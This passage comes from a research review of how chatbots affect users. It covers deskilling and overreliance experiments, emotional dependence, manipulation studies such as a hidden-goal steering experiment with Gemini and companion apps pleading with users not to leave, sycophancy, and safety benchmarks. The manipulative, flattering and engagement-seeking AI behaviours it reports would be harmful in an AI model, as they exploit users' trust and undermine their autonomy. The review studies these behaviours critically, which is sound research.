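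GPT Tutor removed most of the harm, even though its users solved 127% more practice problems than the group without AI. Because the researchers assigned the two versions, the result shows that a chatbot's design can affect how much people learn, and that using AI doesn't in itself cause the harm.

Wrong answers might explain some of the GPT Base group's poor results. Liu and colleagues ruled that explanation out in their own experiments by giving GPT-5 the correct solution to every problem in advance. In their first experiment, American adults worked through 12 fraction problems, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar and some without. The researchers then removed it without warning and set three more problems, which people could skip without penalty. Shen and Tamkin ran a similar experiment with programmers. The average scores without AI were:

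| Experiment | Unaided test | Had AI before the test | Never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, first experiment | Fractions | 57% | 74% |
| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | Fractions | 71% | 77% |
| Shen and Tamkin | Programming quiz | 50% | 67% |

The 17-point gap in the first row is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people with AI could pass that check by asking it for the answers. As a result, 97% of the AI group stayed in the analysis, compared with 74% of the comparison group, which lost more of its weakest members. In the second experiment, the researchers decided whom to exclude using a test taken before anyone had AI, and the gap shrank to six points.

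People in the AI group also gave up more often. They skipped 20% of the final problems in the first experiment, compared with 11% for the other group. In the second, the rates were 10% and 7%, a difference that could be due to chance. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, people who had used AI also performed worse and gave up more often.

How people used the AI seemed to matter. In the second fractions experiment, the 61% who mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems alone, while those who asked for hints or explanations solved 76%. But people chose how to use the AI, so the gap could reflect differences between the people themselves. The 37 people who said they hadn't used it at all solved 89%, compared with 77% for the group who never had access. Neither group had used the AI, so this difference probably comes from the kind of person who chooses not to use it.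 The groups' scores on the earlier test had not differed significantly, so that test had not detected whatever set these people apart.

These experiments lasted about 15 minutes, and the final problems came straight afterwards. The results show that people did worse without the help they had just been using, but not that anyone had lost the ability to work with fractions. Part of the gap may be because only one group had just practised. Participants also earned the same whether they solved the problems or skipped them, and people may try harder when something depends on the result. A follow-up test a month later would show whether the gap lasts.

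Shen and Tamkin studied people who were learning something new, which is closer to how deskilling might begin at work. They had 52 programmers complete two tasks with an unfamiliar Python library, a collection of ready-made code. Half could use an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on how the library works and how to find faults in code that uses it.

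Faster work doesn't explain the AI group's lower score, since the time saved was too small to distinguish from chance. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports that the gap in scores was largest on questions about finding errors. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because they ran into errors and had to fix them.

The researchers also watched recordings of every participant and identified six ways of using the assistant. In the three that kept people thinking, such as asking for an explanation of the code or asking only about concepts, average quiz scores ranged from 65% to 86%. In the other three, they ranged from 24% to 39%. These differences are large, but there were only 26 people, or about four per pattern, and again the participants chose their own approach.

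GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer coding tools may save much more time. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports that coding agents, which carry out programming tasks with little supervision, improve productivity but still harm understanding. Some companies may accept that harm. If an agent writes all of a firm's code and checks it more reliably than people can, a junior programmer's poor quiz score may matter little to the firm. It matters more to the programmer, who may need the knowledge in a later job, and to any firm that expects its staff to catch the agent's mistakes.

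### Which measurement detects which problem?

The three kinds of dependence show up in different measurements, so an evaluator who uses only one could easily miss the other two.

| Measurement | Emotional dependence | Overreliance | Deskilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same questionnaire before, during and after use | Can detect a growing need for the chatbot and less contact with others | Weak, because people don't notice the errors they accept | Weak, because people may misjudge their own ability |
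| Correct answers mixed with deliberate mistakes | No | Can show whether people accept wrong answers as readily as right ones | Partly, if people used to be able to spot the mistakes |
| A test without the AI | No | No | Can detect a lower score than that of similar people who never had AI |
| A period without access | Can reveal distress, and whether contact with others recovers | Can reveal whether people do better without it | Can reveal whether they can still do the task |

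Time spent with a chatbot isn't in the table because it has too many possible explanations. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* notes that people with similar amounts of use may be enjoying the chatbot casually, seeking occasional reassurance or relying on it as a central way to manage their emotions.

A period without access can provide evidence about all three problems, and sometimes one occurs without researchers arranging it, as when Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study by Kreitmeir and Raschky that used the ban to examine 36,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Less experienced programmers worked faster and wrote better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became slightly slower at routine tasks.

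The beginners' result looks like overreliance, since they did better once they could no longer use the tool. If they had lost the skills they needed, they should have done worse. But the ban affected an early version of ChatGPT, and removing a much better tool today might have the opposite effect, so an evaluator would have to repeat such a study as models improve.

Distress during an outage is not enough to show emotional dependence, because people also get upset when their phone breaks. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* proposes separating a need for what AI can do from a bond with one particular AI. Researchers could test this by replacing a volunteer's usual chatbot with an equally capable one. A volunteer who only needed help with emails should adapt quickly, but one who misses the old chatbot for weeks, and whose daily life suffers, has a problem that a general scale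 of AI use might not detect.

Researchers should not cut off people's access to a chatbot without warning. Morrin notes that psychotherapy tends to have worse results when it ends early or against a patient's wishes, and that losing a chatbot abruptly could also have psychological consequences. It would be safer to ask volunteers to take a week off at a time they choose, and to give them a person to call if they struggle. In Jonas's case, the researchers could record how he slept and whether he wrote to his tutor himself, then check a month later whether he was ringing his sister again.

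## Why is manipulation hard to measure, and what have studies found?

Taking a chatbot away can show whether someone depends on it, but not whether it manipulated them, because a belief may outlast the conversation that produced it and the person may never suspect manipulation. Evaluators have to study the influence itself, so they first need to decide which kinds count as manipulation.

### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion

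*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) treats persuasion as any influence aimed at changing what someone believes or does. Rational persuasion offers facts and reasons, which the other person is free to examine and reject. Manipulation bypasses people's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Deception is manipulation in which someone deliberately causes a false belief. Coercion is different because it takes options away.

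Suppose a financial adviser wants a widow to move her savings into a risky fund. Showing her the fund's results in both good and bad years is rational persuasion. Telling her that her husband would have been ashamed of her caution is manipulation. Inventing the results is deception, and refusing to release her money until she agrees is coercion.

Manipulation can do harm in two ways. Akbulut and colleagues call the attempt to subvert someone's reasoning a process harm, which occurs even if the attempt fails. An outcome harm occurs only if the person changes their mind or behaviour and is worse off as a result. If the widow ignores the remark about her husband, the adviser has still wronged her, but her savings are safe. The EU's ban on manipulative AI mainly covers outcome harms.

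Each kind of harm needs its own measure. Propensity is how often a model uses manipulative techniques, and an evaluator can estimate it from transcripts. Efficacy is how much people's beliefs or actions change as a result, which an evaluator can measure only by studying people.

### Why the usual tests miss it

Now suppose the widow asks a chatbot about the fund. It replies warmly that the fund gained 25% last year, that many people her age have bought it, and that the current offer closes on Friday. All of this is true, but the chatbot doesn't mention that the fund lost 25% the year before. The reply passes the usual tests for toxicity, accuracy and refusal, and she gives it a thumbs-up. The accuracy test doesn't detect the omission because it checks only the claims the reply makes.

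The effect also depends on who is reading. A retired accountant might look up the fund's history and forget about the offer, while someone with nobody to ask might move their savings that evening. A score for the text would be the same for both. A model may also manipulate only the people who are susceptible to it. Williams and colleagues found this behavior in models they trained on simulated approval.

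Manipulation is also hard to measure because most definitions require the manipulator to act deliberately, and a transcript doesn't show whether a model was pursuing an aim. Evaluators can avoid this problem by giving the model an aim, or by counting manipulative techniques regardless of intention.

### Counting manipulative replies

Counting is cheaper, and Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DarkBench*, built an early benchmark that does it. Its subject is dark patterns, a term from web design for tricks that lead people to do things they didn't intend, such as hiding the button that cancels a subscription. The benchmark has 660 prompts in six categories, and language models judge the replies. These were the average results for 14 models:

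| Category | What counts as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | Changing the meaning of a text while summarising or rephrasing it | 79% |
| User retention | Encouraging a false sense of friendship | 77% |
| Harmful generation | Producing harmful content, such as misinformation | 55% |
| Anthropomorphism | Claiming or implying that the chatbot is a person | 35% |
| Brand bias | Favouring the developer's own products | 29% |
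| Sycophancy | Being even slightly dishonest to reinforce the user's views | 13% |

The overall average was 48%, but Kran and colleagues wrote the prompts to provoke these behaviours, so the figure doesn't show how often chatbots manipulate people in ordinary use. One category covers writing misinformation on request, which isn't really manipulating the user, since the chatbot is doing what the user wants.

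The averages also hide large differences between categories. Claude 3 Opus had one of the lowest overall rates, at 33%, but failed 84% of the user-retention prompts. An earlier version of GPT-4o was sycophantic in only 16% of its replies, in results published a month before OpenAI had to withdraw its flattering update. The benchmark may have understated sycophancy, or the update may have been much worse than the tested version.

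All 14 models are now old. *DarkBench+* (Liu, Jing and colleagues, March 2026) extended the benchmark to 2,088 prompts in Chinese and English and tested nearly 40 models. It also examined the reasoning that some models show users before answering, and found significant risks of manipulation there.

Another kind of test measures whether a model will agree to persuade people of something terrible. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, asked models to argue for things such as radicalisation. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models almost never complied, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request. This shows which models will make such arguments, but not whether anyone would find them convincing. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) makes a similar point about research on dark patterns, most of which scores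 what models write rather than how users experience it.

### Google DeepMind's nine studies

Akbulut and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, used Gemini 3 Pro to measure both propensity and efficacy. They ran nine studies with 10,101 people, one study for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the United Kingdom, the United States and India).

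Participants first gave their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy studies, they rated their support for a proposal, such as reforming farm subsidies. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary sum between two fictional funds, one stable and one risky. In the health studies, they chose between two fictional food supplements.

The researchers then assigned each person at random to one of three conditions:

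- **Information cards:** the person read a set of cards that favoured one side, without using AI.
- **Non-explicit steering:** the person talked to the model for at least five exchanges. The model had a hidden goal, which was to win them over to one side, and instructions not to deceive them or make things up.
- **Explicit steering:** the model had the same kind of hidden goal, along with instructions to use particular manipulative techniques.

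Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and had a chance to act on it. They could sign a petition or ask to speak to an adviser. They could also give up some of their bonus pay to support a campaign or try a supplement, or they could stake a separate bonus on their investment plan. The petition, the campaign groups and the investments were fictitious too, but participants didn't learn this until the end.

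The table shows how many people who started on the other side switched to the model's side, and how many people put money behind their final opinion. The percentages come from the counts that Akbulut and colleagues published.

| | Information cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched sides: policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Switched sides: finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
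| Switched sides: health | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Committed money: policy | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Committed money: finance | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Committed money: health | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The model did best in finance. Akbulut and colleagues report the results as odds ratios, and with explicit steering the odds of switching were 3.4 times as high as with the cards. The odds ratios were 2.1 for policy and 1.4 for health. (An odds ratio of 3.4 doesn't mean 3.4 times as many people. The share who switched in finance rose from 35% to 65%, which is a little less than double.)

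People changed their minds more readily than they committed money. The model had a statistically significant effect on financial commitments only when the subject was finance. In the policy studies, 34% of people who read the cards were willing to sign the petition, compared with 39% and 40% of those who talked to the model.

The poor results in health may have more to do with the cards than with the model. The health cards looked like reviews from a focus group, and they persuaded people more often than the other cards did. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less helpful on health, perhaps because of its built-in safeguards. A developer who tested only health might have decided that the model was hardly persuasive and missed the alarming results in finance.

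Results also differed by country, particularly between India and the other two. People in India were more likely to commit themselves on health and policy, though fewer became more convinced of their opinions. But the researchers pooled the conditions for this comparison, so some of the difference may reflect how readily people in each country sign petitions or give money in general.

### More manipulation, about the same effect

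To measure propensity, Akbulut and colleagues had an LLM judge search the policy conversations for eight manipulative techniques, including appeals to guilt or fear, false promises, false urgency, and "othering", which means blaming or maligning an out-group. The judge found at least one technique in 30.3% of replies when the model was instructed to manipulate people (explicit steering), and in 8.8% when it was not (non-explicit steering).

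Yet 49% of people switched sides on policy in one condition and 46% in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that propensity doesn't consistently predict efficacy.

With about 500 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 3 points in favour of the less manipulative version to about 10 points in favour of the more manipulative one. Manipulation might therefore have helped quite a lot without the study detecting it. In health, the explicitly steered model won over significantly more people than the other version. The researchers didn't count techniques in the health conversations, so nobody knows how much more manipulative the model was in those conversations.

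People were less likely to come to agree with the model when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it maligned an out-group or cast doubt on sources such as the news media. These are only correlations. A model might, for example, turn to guilt because someone is already resisting.

Still, the findings are a problem for any test that only counts manipulative phrases. Appeals to fear and guilt were among the most common techniques, so a developer could greatly lower a model's score by training it to avoid them. If the correlations reflect cause and effect, the model would then be slightly better at changing people's minds. People who object to manipulation in itself should welcome the lower score, but it wouldn't show whether users were safer from bad decisions.

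Measured failure rates are also less reliable than they look, because people and LLM judges can disagree about whether a sentence is, for example, an appeal to guilt. The LLM judge was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% of the time on a set of difficult ones. On a small sample, it agreed with experts only slightly more often than expected by chance, and ordinary people agreed with the experts even less.

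When simulated users replaced the participants, the judge found manipulative techniques in 64.5% of replies with explicit steering and 22.3% without, more than twice the rates in conversations with real people. Akbulut and colleagues think simulated users behave differently enough to draw out different replies. A benchmark that relies on them may therefore mismeasure even a model's propensity to manipulate.

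### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

The Google DeepMind studies gave a model a goal and observed how the model pursued it. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, looked for manipulation in products people already use. They focused on the moment when a user says goodbye, because a company that earns money from ads or subscriptions has a reason to keep the user talking. In three sets of chatbot data, between 11% and 23% of conversations included a farewell, and longer conversations were more likely to include one.

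The researchers tested six companion apps 200 times each. GPT-4o played the user, chatted for four exchanges and then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers judged whether each reply to the farewell was manipulative. They counted 59% of replies as manipulative on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, had none.

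De Freitas and colleagues report an average of 37.4%, which leaves out Flourish. Including it lowers the average to 31%. Their abstract also describes the 1,200 farewells as real, although GPT-4o wrote the user's side of the chats. Neither detail changes the main finding that manipulative replies were common on several popular apps and absent from one, so companion apps can evidently work without them.

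Some of the coding is debatable, since a friend might well say "You're leaving already?" without manipulating anyone. On three of the apps, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and some people may choose a possessive character because they enjoy the drama. The study doesn't establish whether the companies designed the replies or the models learned them in training.

To find out whether the replies work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then send a farewell. Each person got one of six replies at random and could leave or keep chatting. On average, they did the following:

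| Reply to the farewell | Time stayed | Messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a calm and peaceful day | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Grabs the user's arm and forbids them to go | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Complains that the user hasn't answered | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

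De Freitas and colleagues describe this as up to 14 times as much engagement, measured by the number of messages. The figure sounds more dramatic than it is because people who got the neutral reply sent hardly any messages. The most effective reply kept people in the chat for an extra 82 seconds.

The researchers attribute the extra messages mainly to curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment, and many of the messages were just polite. Three-quarters of the people who wrote back after a manipulative reply repeated that they were leaving. In another experiment, the "one more thing" reply worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so it seems to be effective even without much of a relationship.

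The experiment has two weaknesses. The researchers told people when to say goodbye, so nobody was leaving for a reason of their own. The neutral reply also closed the conversation, while the others invited an answer. A harmless question about the user's evening plans might also have kept people talking, and without that comparison it is hard to say how much of the effect comes from manipulation.

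In a final experiment, people read one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The most effective reply, "one more thing", had the lowest average rating, at 43 out of 100, compared with 46 for a neutral goodbye and 74 for a reply in which the chatbot grabbed the user's arm. Participants found "one more thing" more manipulative than the neutral goodbye, but apparently didn't mind much. De Freitas (2026) later reported that curiosity is less likely to make people stay when they see a manipulative intention.

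A phrase counter would probably also miss "One more thing." The phrase is polite, contains no false claim, and doesn't obviously match any of the eight techniques on Google DeepMind's list.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The largest experiments so far suggest that AI gains more persuasive power from using facts and evidence than from tailoring its arguments to each person, though many people worry that it will study and exploit individual weaknesses. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point on a 100-point scale of agreement. Telling the model to use facts and evidence raised its effect from 8.3 points to 10.6, more than any other strategy they tried. Appeals to moral values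 were less effective than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible.

Much of this evidence was wrong, which undercuts what would otherwise be good news, since rational persuasion is supposed to rely on evidence. When one version of GPT-4o was instructed to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers also used a second model to pick the most persuasive of several candidate replies. For open models, this increased both persuasion and the share of inaccurate claims, though accuracy fell by only about two percentage points.

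The false claims seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told a model to fabricate information, it didn't become more persuasive. However, its share of inaccurate claims rose by only about 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test of whether lying persuades people.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI models were more persuasive than elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points. The models still won after the debaters had practised against the AI and seen what it would have said in their place. The gap closed only when the researchers forced the AI to write short messages at human speed, which cut the number of checkable claims it made per conversation from 37 to about 12.

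Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, so 37 claims is roughly one every 23 seconds, which is too fast for anyone to check. Participants didn't seem to notice the errors, since the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

These results make it harder to say where persuasion ends and manipulation begins. Each claim is a reason, so a judge who reads the replies one by one will find ordinary argument. But rational persuasion is supposed to work only if the evidence survives scrutiny, and here people barely had a chance to scrutinize it. However, human persuaders who made more claims were also more persuasive, and few people would call a well-prepared debater a manipulator. Slowing the AI down also gave people more time to think, so the experiment can't show whether the number of claims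 or the lack of time made the AI more persuasive.

A test that measures only opinions could also mislead about what people will do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments about real petitions, with 14,779 British adults. Talking to an AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in one experiment and 19.7 points in the other. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that won the most signatures. Giving information was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight strategies for getting signatures, though it still increased them. Opinions shifted mostly among people who didn't already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did.

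In the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions. Fifteen versions are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but a developer would be unwise to assume that a model that barely changes opinions can't change behaviour.

### Paid strangers and short chats

Researchers can't ethically manipulate people into serious harm, so Akbulut and colleagues invented the funds and supplements, and the most anyone could lose was a small bonus. A person who would risk a dollar on a chatbot's advice might not risk their savings. But someone in real financial trouble may be easier to frighten than a volunteer filling in a survey.

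The volunteers also had no history with the chatbot. De Freitas found in earlier research that about half of Replika's users have a romantic relationship with their AI companion, according to Harvard Gazette's *'I exist solely for you, remember?'* (2025). "I exist solely for you" was the least effective of the manipulative goodbyes among people who had talked to the chatbot for 15 minutes, but it might be the most effective among people who had talked to it every night for a year. Guilt, which played no detectable part in the experiment, might also matter a great deal for those users.

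A short chat also gives a model little time to learn about someone or influence them. Over several months, a chatbot could learn which subjects upset someone, or gradually make them doubt their friends. Personalisation added little in the political experiments, but the models had only a few facts about each person and a single conversation to use them in.

Companies could study attached users without adding any manipulation. They could turn off the app's pleading goodbye messages for a random half of these users, then compare how the two groups feel about the app a month later.

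### Are the effects too small to matter?

Sceptics have a good deal of evidence on their side. The effects fade over time. Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with people five to ten months after they had argued with AI models or human experts. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. Outside paid studies, most people also don't spend 14 minutes discussing housing policy with a chatbot.

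Much of what these studies measure may not be manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because it includes people who changed their minds after hearing a good argument. Comparing the model with information cards shows how much more a persuasive conversation influences people than reading does. Comparing explicit with non-explicit steering comes closer to isolating manipulation, but there was no clear difference between them on policy. A sceptic could fairly say nobody has yet shown that AI manipulation works much better than honest argument.

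This is a reasonable reading of single conversations with strangers, but it is less reassuring about products with millions of users, because small effects on each person can add up. If a million people a day said goodbye to a companion app and each stayed 82 seconds longer, the app would gain nearly 23,000 hours of their time every day. No individual would lose much, and people may disagree about whether this is a serious harm or a nuisance. But they would probably agree that the extra time is worth more to the company than to the users, who had said they wanted to leave.

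Repetition could matter more. In the 2025 political experiments, about 40% of GPT-4o's effect was still there after a month. Suppose each conversation moves someone by 10 points, 40% of the total shift survives each month, and the person has one such conversation a month. The shift just after a conversation, *S*, then settles at the level where

*S* = 10 + 0.4*S*

which gives about 16.7 points, falling to 6.7 just before the next conversation. One chat would leave almost no trace after a year, but a monthly chat would keep the person's opinion permanently shifted.

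That calculation assumes that the effects of repeated conversations add up, which these experiments didn't test. People might tire of a chatbot that keeps making the same point, as Kirk's participants gradually lost interest in the relationship-seeking chatbot. Or they might come to trust it more. Companion apps already have users who come back every evening, while political campaigns would struggle to get enough people to talk to a chatbot even once a month.

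## What happens when a missing harm gets its own test?

Companies can more easily test what a chatbot writes to someone who seems too attached to it than find out what a year of conversations does to a user. Since October 2025, developers and academics have built several such tests, along with tests of how chatbots respond to people in crisis. Newer chatbots score much better on some of these tests than older ones. But the tests score what the chatbot writes, so a better score doesn't show that fewer users become dependent.

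### OpenAI's test for emotional reliance

OpenAI published two new tests in October 2025, six months after it withdrew its flattering update to GPT-4o. One covers emotional reliance, and the other covers replies to people who show signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares ChatGPT's default model from August with the version that replaced it on 3 October, which OpenAI had worked on with more than 170 mental health experts. An LLM judge checked each reply against OpenAI's policies, and the score is the share of replies that did not break them. These are some of the results:

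| Test | August 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance (new) | 0.507 | 0.976 |
| Delusions, psychosis and mania (new) | 0.273 | 0.926 |
| Instructions for self-harm | 0.805 | 0.890 |
| Threatening harassment | 0.653 | 0.706 |
| Extremism | 0.933 | 0.925 |

ChatGPT improved far more on the two new subjects than on the 11 that OpenAI already tested, where no score rose by more than 13 points. Its scores on the new subjects started lower, so they had more room to rise.

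The tests probably exaggerate the improvement because OpenAI built them around cases that its existing models were handling badly. Suppose two models each fail on 100 out of 10,000 prompts, with only 20 failures in common. On a test made up of the first model's 100 failures, the first model would score 0% and the second 80%, although the two fail equally often overall. OpenAI warns that the error rates don't represent average use. More broadly, it estimates that the update reduced undesirable responses by 65% to 80%, while the failure rate on the emotional-reliance test fell by 95%, from 49.3% to 2.4%.

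The score measures whether responses comply with OpenAI's policy on unhealthy attachment, not how they affect users. A chatbot could break the policy by telling a woman that nobody else understands her, even if she laughs and closes the app.

In a blog post that accompanied the addendum, OpenAI also estimated that about 0.15% of users active in a given week show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this would be about 1.2 million people.

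This figure is about users, so it is more relevant to dependence than the test score. But it still relies on what people write, and small errors matter when the share is so low. If OpenAI's method wrongly flagged one user in 1,000, those mistakes would make up about two-thirds of the 0.15%. The method would also miss people like Jonas, the invented student, who might talk every night about seminars and sleep without ever mentioning how he feels about the chatbot.

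An estimate like this would be most useful if OpenAI repeated it with the same method after every update. If replies kept improving while the share of attached users stayed the same, the company would have reason to think that better replies were not enough to reduce attachment.

OpenAI has since moved to long simulated conversations and, for GPT-6 Astra, to the safe completion rate, so newer scores aren't comparable with the 0.976 from October 2025. The newer scores still depend on OpenAI's policies, so a policy change could alter a score even if the model stayed the same.

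### Tests from outside the companies

Outside researchers can choose their own rules. For the *EUDAIMONIA* benchmark, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) consulted psychologists and people who work on online safety, and wrote a code for how chatbots should behave socially. Under the code, a chatbot should be open about not being human, protect its users' relationships with other people, and not keep conversations going longer than users want. The benchmark tests nine specific requirements, such as not flattering users and not claiming to have a body or hobbies.

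The test messages come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Of the 969 messages, 322 are real and 647 are versions that language models rewrote to make failures more likely. The rewritten messages seem realistic, since annotators asked to pick the real message from a pair were right only 29% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

Huang and colleagues checked a requirement for a given message only if at least one of three older models had broken it in response to that message. This produced 3,147 checks. Because they all cover situations where chatbots are known to fail, the violation rates are useful for comparing models but don't show how often chatbots misbehave in ordinary use.

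The researchers released the messages in May 2026 with results for 22 models. The best of these, GPT-5.5, violated 27.2% of the checks. The researchers have since added four models from September 2026. Grok-4.7 violated 13.8%, GPT-6 Astra 19.2% and Claude Opus 5.5 28.6%. Grok-3, which xAI released 19 months before Grok-4.7, had the worst rate, at 67.3%.

By September, developers could have trained their models on the published messages. Huang and colleagues checked for this with 229 longer conversations that they had kept private. Grok-4.7 and GPT-6 Astra again had the lowest rates, 20.1% and 24.0%, so their progress wasn't limited to messages they might have seen. (These rates are higher partly because a check fails if any of several replies violates it.)

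Chatbots often fail to mention that they are AI systems when a user seems to be treating them as a person, a persistent problem that the overall rate doesn't show. Grok-4.7 failed 53.1% of these checks and GPT-6 Astra failed 58.9%. Claude Opus 5.5 did 16.3 points worse on them than its predecessor, even though its overall rate was slightly better.

Some people will disagree with the code and might reasonably prefer a chatbot that expresses feelings. Huang and colleagues accept that informed adults may override a rule, for example by asking for role-play. They also describe a violation as behaviour that earlier research links to risk, not as evidence that anyone was harmed.

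ImpactBench, which Archiwaranguprok and colleagues released in October 2026, covers far more subjects. It has 809 metrics, of which 460 are for behaviour that helps people and 349 are for behaviour that harms them. A language model wrote six scenarios for each metric, three with a teenager and three with an adult, and the researchers ran all of them on ten models:

809 metrics × 6 scenarios × 10 models = 48,540 conversations

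Another language model played the user for six turns and tried to provoke a failure. In one scenario, a learner can't decide between a design course and a programming course and presses the chatbot to choose. An LLM judge then assessed whether the conversation contained the behaviour being tested.

The models showed the helpful behaviour in 68.7% of evaluations but avoided the harmful behaviour in only 53.1%. They did worst on learning and skills, where they avoided harm in 16.3%. In one conversation, a chatbot's first reply asked for the student's own ideas, which would have counted as good teaching if only that reply had been scored. The chatbot then wrote the thesis statement, the outline and the whole essay.

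These percentages describe chatbots under deliberate pressure. According to MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, they don't show how often a behaviour occurs in ordinary use or how it affects users. Some are also hard to interpret. In emotional conversations, the models avoided "soliciting continued engagement" only 1.7% of the time. Either nearly every chatbot tries to keep upset people talking, or the metric also counts the kind of follow-up question a friend or doctor would ask. ImpactBench publishes its transcripts, so readers can check.

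The averages also depend on which benchmarks people happened to contribute. The metrics come from 26 benchmarks, and if someone added 50 more on flattery, the overall figure would move towards the models' results on flattery. When the researchers changed the weights or left out one benchmark at a time, some closely ranked models swapped places. ImpactBench sensibly doesn't name a best model and lets readers focus on the subjects they care about.

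### Recognising a crisis is easier than helping

Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, took a different approach. Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026), in *DistressBench*, tested 25 models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's messages. They also produced a checklist for each conversation, rewriting most of a language model's draft and adding many items of their own. Each item has a weight from 1 to 20, and the score is:

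score = weight of the items the reply satisfies ÷ total weight of the checklist

Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 did best, at 88.4%, and the median model scored 71.4%. Model answers that clinicians had revised scored 98.7%. The results for different parts of the checklists show where chatbots fall short:

| What the clinicians wanted | Median model | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| No moralising | 98% | 99% |
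| No harmful content | 95% | 97% |
| Compassion | 85% | 97% |
| Recognising the crisis | 83% | 93% |
| Practical routes to help | 70% | 87% |
| Calming the situation | 46% | 75% |
| A safety disclaimer | 8% | 85% |

Chatbots do well at holding back but less well at doing something useful. A test that counted only refusals and harmful replies would miss most of their failures to be useful.

In 35.3% of the study's conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it left out at least one step towards help that the clinicians had asked for, such as a particular crisis service. Most of these users were still offered some route to human help, but in 18% of the incomplete cases the final reply offered none, and in 5.5% no reply did. Those cases make up about 6% and 2% of all fully recognised crises, which is far less than 35.3% but still serious when someone's life may be at risk.

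### How much depends on the judge?

People disagree about what counts as a harmful reply, so changing the scoring can matter as much as changing the chatbot. To measure this, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, had 13 open models answer the prompts from five popular benchmarks of harmful requests. They then scored every reply with each benchmark's scoring method, which includes the language model that acts as judge and the rules it follows.

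Here is what happened to the replies to one benchmark's prompts, ForbiddenQuestions:

| Scoring method | Replies judged unsafe |
|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | 45% |
| HarmEval | 35% |
| HEx-PHI | 29% |
| JailbreakBench | 12% |

The replies are the same in every row. ForbiddenQuestions treats almost any answer as unsafe, while JailbreakBench counts an answer as unsafe only if it contains specific harmful details. A developer could truthfully report that 97% or 12% of these replies were unsafe, depending on the method.

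Changing the scoring method generally moved the results more than changing the prompts did. The median standard deviation was 15.5 percentage points for scoring methods and 9.9 for prompts. But this pattern held for only eight of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell treat it as suggestive. The safest and least safe models stayed near the ends of the ranking under most combinations. Models in the middle moved much more, and one model adapted for finance shifted by nine places.

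Agreement also depended on the subject. The benchmarks ranked the models similarly on fraud, with an average correlation of 0.84, but the correlation fell to 0.29 on privacy. None of the five benchmarks covers dependence, but it probably resembles privacy more than fraud, because whether "I'm always here for you" is harmful depends heavily on who reads it.

The newer tests look more stable, but they were checked by changing the judges while keeping the rules the same. The ranking in EUDAIMONIA hardly changed when Huang and colleagues used judges from other companies, and DistressBench gave almost the same ranking with an entirely different panel of judges. Khan and Hadfield-Menell changed both the judges and the rules, which is closer to what happens when two organisations each build a test for dependence.

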